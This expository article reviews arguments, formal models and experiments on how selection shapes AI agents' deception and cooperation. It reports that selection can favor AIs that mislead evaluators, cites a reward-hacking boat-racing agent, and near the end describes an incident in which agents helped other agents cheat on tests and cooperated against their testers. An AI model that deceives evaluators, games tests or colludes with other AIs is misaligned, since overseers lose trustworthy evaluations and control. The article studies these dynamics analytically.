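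Muir's experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. Egg producers also compete, but they have no reason to want violent hens, because deaths reduce egg production. They can still make deaths more common by selecting individual hens for breeding instead of whole cages. AI developers likewise have reason to offer whatever customers will pay for, and many customers would pay for an agent they can trust not to break the law on their behalf. Hendrycks's argument is strongest when the harm falls on someone other than the customer or when the customer cannot detect it. His textbook recommends a kind of domestication, in which people reduce the competitive pressure, select AIs that faithfully assist them, and let those AIs keep the others in check.

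The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar objection in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without a formal model. Cowen wanted any such model to include people's tendency to copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least early on, and noted that most people do not look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. He also wanted it to include people's ability to give AIs incentives through contracts. If an agent cares only about its average payoff, its owner can motivate it to work well by letting it keep everything it earns above a fixed fee. If AIs stopped working altogether, people might stop investing in them.

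Hendrycks's paper contains a partial reply. An AI can spread by being useful or by merely appearing useful, and people who choose the AIs that please them may not notice the difference. Contracts have the same weakness because they can reward only what the owner can observe. But without a model, Hendrycks could not show when deception would outcompete usefulness.

### Formal models of AI evolution

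In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AIs that design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each design gets. A design's fitness is its share of computing power. Because an AI can redesign itself completely in one generation, Harris replaces random mutation with an endlessly branching tree of programs that never returns to an earlier design. An AI's long-run success depends on its own fitness and on how good its descendants are at designing successful descendants.

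Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because an AI might design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and so on. Harris proves that fitness reaches the highest attainable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself. Even then, the outcome can be catastrophic for people if fitness is only loosely related to their interests and there is no limit to how bad the outcome can get.

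Harris also proves that if real usefulness and deception both add to fitness, selection favors both. Suppose one AI has a true ability of 8, and another has 7 but gains 3 more points by misleading its evaluators. If they start out equally common and leave exact copies in proportion to their scores, the deceptive AI is more than nine times as common as the honest one after ten generations. The honest AI would be almost four times as common if only true ability counted. If people copy the AIs that please them, as Cowen expects, they may therefore end up with AIs that are both capable and deceptive.

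Harris suggests basing reproduction on well-defined tasks instead of human judgment, but tasks can have loopholes too. Hendrycks describes an AI in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by repeatedly hitting the same three targets without ever finishing the course. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AIs, and its programs do not adjust their designs in response to what other AIs do. The model is therefore relevant to how AIs would treat people, but not to whether they would cooperate with each other.

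Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, does include groups. He applies the Price equation to firms, with performance as the trait, and keeps the between-group term but replaces the within-group term with the average across firms of four covariances:

Cov(w_h, π_h) + Cov(w_AI, π_AI) + Cov(w_h, π_AI) + Cov(w_AI, π_h)

Here *w* is fitness, π is performance and *h* stands for human. The four covariances add up to the ordinary within-group term if each unit in the firm is a person paired with an AI, and the pair's fitness and performance are each the sum of the person's and the AI's. If people and AIs are separate members of the firm, the exact division is different.

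The third covariance comes closest to measuring whether AIs cooperate with people. If human fitness means keeping a job or gaining influence, the covariance is positive where people do well alongside high-performing AIs and negative where better AIs displace them. Harré hopes to improve the outcome with rules like those Elinor Ostrom found in communities that successfully manage shared resources. But predicting whether the covariance will be positive requires a separate account of how each AI's behavior affects the people around it, which neither his equation nor Price's provides.

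## Experiments that apply selection to populations of AI agents

Researchers have started putting language models into small artificial economies to measure how AI agents affect each other's success. The simplest of these experiments has no interaction between agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of twenty agents that solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and left the market if its balance fell below zero. Its replacement received a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. New agents therefore inherited only a prompt, and selection acted on individuals.

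Agents earned 100 units for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, each wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy in that market rose from 37% to 94%. In the other market, wrong answers had no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote, and working through a problem step by step takes many tokens. An agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

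The agents could not have decided to cut corners, because they did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control without selection, in which they chose at random which two agents to remove each round and which to copy. Accuracy in the control rose to 67%, possibly by chance. Since rewriting the prompts did not lower accuracy there, the fall to 10% was due to selection.

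The experiment supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can produce harmful traits that nobody intended. But agents in this market earned as much for wrong answers as for right ones, and real customers would pay equally for both only if they could not tell the difference. The experiment also does not test cooperation, since no agent's answers affected another agent's earnings.

### Early experiments on cooperation

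In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes applied selection to a game in which an agent can give up resources so that another receives more. After each of ten generations, the more successful half of the twelve agents survived, and new agents wrote their strategies with advice from the survivors. Selection therefore acted on individuals. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 and decreased with GPT-4o. The experiment had no control, so Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the models tended to rewrite strategies in one direction regardless of selection.

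GPT-4o agents cooperated more successfully in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*. Fifty agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agents inherited prompts in English, French or Hindi, with mutations, over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in all three languages, but its stability depended heavily on which agents played each other. The same model can therefore become more or less cooperative depending on the game and the structure of the population.

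### Groups of four and groups of 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, varied the size of the groups. They simulated 512 users, each of whom picks one of three models and tells it to be either cooperative or selfish. The model describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a program. The program plays 20-round games in randomly formed groups. In each round, its input includes how many of the other players cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

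After four games, each user compares earnings with another user chosen at random and may copy that user's model and instruction, a process called payoff-biased imitation. The copier draws a new strategy of the same kind, so users inherit a model and an instruction but not a particular program. Selection acts on individuals and is weak. A user copies someone with equal earnings half the time, and the largest possible gap in earnings raises that probability only to 73%. Small differences still add up over the simulation's 2,000 generations.

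The users' agents play three games:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes one.
- In the shared resource game, players harvest a stock that grows back, unless everyone takes as much as possible and destroys it.

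The table gives the results for the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total earnings on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Cooperative prompts, groups of 4 | Cooperative prompts, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

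Random changes were as likely to make an uncooperative prompt cooperative as the reverse, so without selection about half the prompts would be cooperative. Therefore, even in groups of four, selection worked against cooperative prompts in the first two games and favored them only slightly in the third.

But a selfish prompt does not always produce selfish behavior. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to differences in earnings, the share of cooperative prompts in the shared resource game fell to 12% with groups of four, yet welfare rose to 94%. By then, 87% of users had a Gemini model with a selfish prompt, and those agents managed the resource well in small groups. Selection also did not cause all the problems in large groups. In the same game, welfare was only 50% in groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini agents with cooperative prompts.

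### Whether group selection explains the difference

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped cooperative prompts in groups of four. Small groups are more likely to consist only of cooperative agents, and the success of those groups could make up for what cooperative agents lose in mixed groups.

This cannot work for agents that always contribute, because unconditional altruism declines under random grouping at any group size. In a public goods group of four, an agent that contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5, a net loss of 0.5. If V is the total variance in giving, the between-group term is +0.25V and the within-group term is −0.75V. In groups of 64, the agent gets back only 0.03 and loses about 0.97, so altruism declines faster.

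Most of the programs were conditional, though, which changes the result. Suppose cooperative agents contribute in the first round and afterwards only if all the others contributed in the round before, which is close to how Gemini's cooperative agents typically played. Four such agents earn 40 units each over 20 rounds. A selfish agent that never contributes earns only 21.5 in a group with three of them, because they stop contributing after the first round. A cooperative agent in a mixed group earns only half a unit less than if it had been selfish. On average, cooperative agents earn more than selfish ones once they make up 30% of the population. In groups of 64, the threshold would be 95%, because a single selfish member ends cooperation for everyone.

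Sober and Wilson would still call this group selection, since selfish agents earn more than cooperative ones in every mixed group and only the success of fully cooperative groups offsets this advantage. West, Griffin and Gardner would call it mutual benefit, because a cooperative agent can gain from the contributions its own behavior encourages. Under either name, it depends on agents being able to respond to each other over many rounds.

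Willis and colleagues also varied the number of games that users play before comparing earnings. They expected group selection to be stronger with fewer games, because earnings then depend more on landing in a good group. But when they raised the number from 4 to 16, the shares of cooperative prompts in groups of four were 40%, 19% and 54%, almost the same as before. This counts against lucky groupings as the explanation. Conditional cooperation fits the result better, since its average earnings do not depend on the number of games.

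### One group or many

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept the groups at six agents and varied the population size. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collects less than 120 units in total (an equal share is 20 per player), a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings with a known probability.

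Huynh and colleagues measured how much five commercial models earned in groups with copies of themselves and with each other. They then calculated which model would spread if agents copied others who earned more. In this setup, agents inherit a whole model, and selection again acts on individuals. The two models that matter most for the outcome are Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly 2 per round, and Qwen3-235B, which usually did the same for nine rounds and then gave nothing in the last. As a result, groups of Qwen agents reached the target in only 2% of games.

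When the whole population is a single group of six, selection favors Qwen, the model that gives the least. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups then reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of thirty that forms groups at random, selection favors Gemini at both moderate and high risk. At low risk, it favors Qwen in both populations.

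The case of a single Qwen agent among Gemini agents shows why. At 90% risk, the Qwen agent keeps 22 units and each Gemini agent keeps 20, provided they escape the catastrophe. Groups with one Qwen and five Gemini agents reached the target in 11 of 30 games across all risk levels. At that rate, the Qwen agent can expect 9.5 units and its partners 8.6. If there is only one group, the Qwen agent earns the most and the others copy it, even though its play has reduced everyone's expected earnings by more than half. In a population of thirty, most Gemini agents are in groups without Qwen and keep all 20 units, so the Gemini average is about 18 and Qwen earns the least. With just seven agents, the Gemini average is already 10.5, more than Qwen's 9.5, which fits the finding that the favored model changes at seven or eight agents.

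Contributing is not altruistic in the larger population, since the Qwen agent would itself earn far more by giving its last 2 units. The larger population only allows selection to favor a contribution that returns more to the contributor than it gives up. Huynh and colleagues also found limits to this result, since the winner can change if selection is weak or one of the models is missing.

So larger groups hurt cooperation in one study and larger populations helped it in the other. Both effects follow from how much groups differ. If a population of *N* agents splits at random into groups of *n*, the expected share of variation that lies between groups is

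(N − n) / (n(N − 1))

For the 512 users, this share falls from 25% in groups of four to 1.4% in groups of 64. In the study with groups of six, it rises from zero in a population of six to 14% in a population of thirty. Larger groups resemble each other more because differences among their members average out, while a larger population provides more groups to compare. The rule Hendrycks quotes from Traulsen and Nowak follows the same pattern. A company therefore weakens selection for cooperation by adding agents to a single shared project and strengthens it by setting up more projects of the same size. The gain from more projects is limited, because with groups of six the share can never exceed one sixth, however large the population becomes.

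In all the experiments described above, users or agents copied individuals. Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) compared individual and group selection in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*. According to Huynh and colleagues' summary, the evolving prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. The experimenters chose to select groups, as Muir did with his hens, so the result does not show that a market would select groups on its own.

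### Teamwork without selection

Agents can also cooperate because of their instructions. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested a theory that people cooperate because they meet repeatedly and their groups compete. In each experiment, six agents running the same small model played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the first condition, every agent played every other and sought the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other, and agents sought the highest team score. In the third, agents had both goals and played teammates as well as rivals. Two of the three models tested cooperated most in the third condition, even in first rounds, when they did not know whom they were facing.

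The agents in this tournament did not reproduce, so it cannot show that rivalry selects for cooperation. They may simply have followed their instructions. Two cooperating players earn 6 points together, a cooperator and a defector earn 5, and two defectors earn 2, so cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's total. An unknown opponent is a teammate two times in five in the third condition, but always a rival in the second. That difference alone could make agents more willing to cooperate in first rounds in the third condition.

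Interaction between agents can also change their behavior without any selection. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects depend on the number of agents in unexpected ways. A change in cooperation as groups grow therefore does not by itself show selection.

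A striking case of teamwork occurred outside these games in July 2026, when some OpenAI agents risked failing their own tests to get information that would help other agents cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report by Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, found that the agents that took this risk often had little budget left or thought they had already failed, so many of them gave up little. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that agents also often helped their peers in other ways that did not benefit their own tasks, and that they did not free ride.

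The agents cooperated with each other against the people testing them, as Hendrycks predicts. But they did not reproduce during the incident, so selection among them cannot have produced the behavior, although their earlier training might have. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin offers three hypotheses: training may have made the agents agreeable and so easy to pressure, they may have picked up self-sacrifice from human writing, or developers may have rewarded them for shared goals during training.

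Only the third hypothesis resembles group selection. According to *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, companies typically reward a model for its own answers rather than rewarding a whole team. This training reinforces behavior that raises an agent's own score, so it should remove agents' willingness to give up their scores for others. Team rewards could reinforce that willingness whenever it raises the team's score.
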